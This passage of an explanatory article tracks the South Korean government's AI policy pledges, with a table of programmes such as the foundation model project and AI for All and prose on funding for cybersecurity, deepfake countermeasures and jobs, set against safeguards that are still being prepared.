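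| Continue the foundation model project | Kept so far. The third stage runs to the end of January |
| Provide AI for All | Three groups, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT, are to provide it. The draft budget had 250 billion won for 2027, enough for about 10 million users a day |
| Develop a security model | Due by the end of 2026 |
| Prepare a frontier project | Funded. Applications due in December, start in March |
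| Explain the next stage soon | Kept in outline by Ryu's briefing, 16 days after the post |
| Match speed with safeguards | Some funding, and a promise of safety measures in December |

The last promise is the hardest to judge because the government has made more progress on some parts than others. On cybersecurity, the ministry said in October that it would increase spending on private-sector information security by 44 per cent in 2027, a substantial rise but smaller than the 84 per cent growth in its overall AI budget. The draft budget also included money for technology to combat deepfake crime. On jobs, Ha Jung-woo said on 1 December that he would look to industry for ways to help young people who struggle to find work in the age of AI, but this is not yet a policy.

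Bae's programmes for building AI had budgets, start dates and, in most cases, named companies or a procedure for choosing them. The safeguards had some funding, but the ministry had not yet published comprehensive measures, which Bae still described as a future task in late November.
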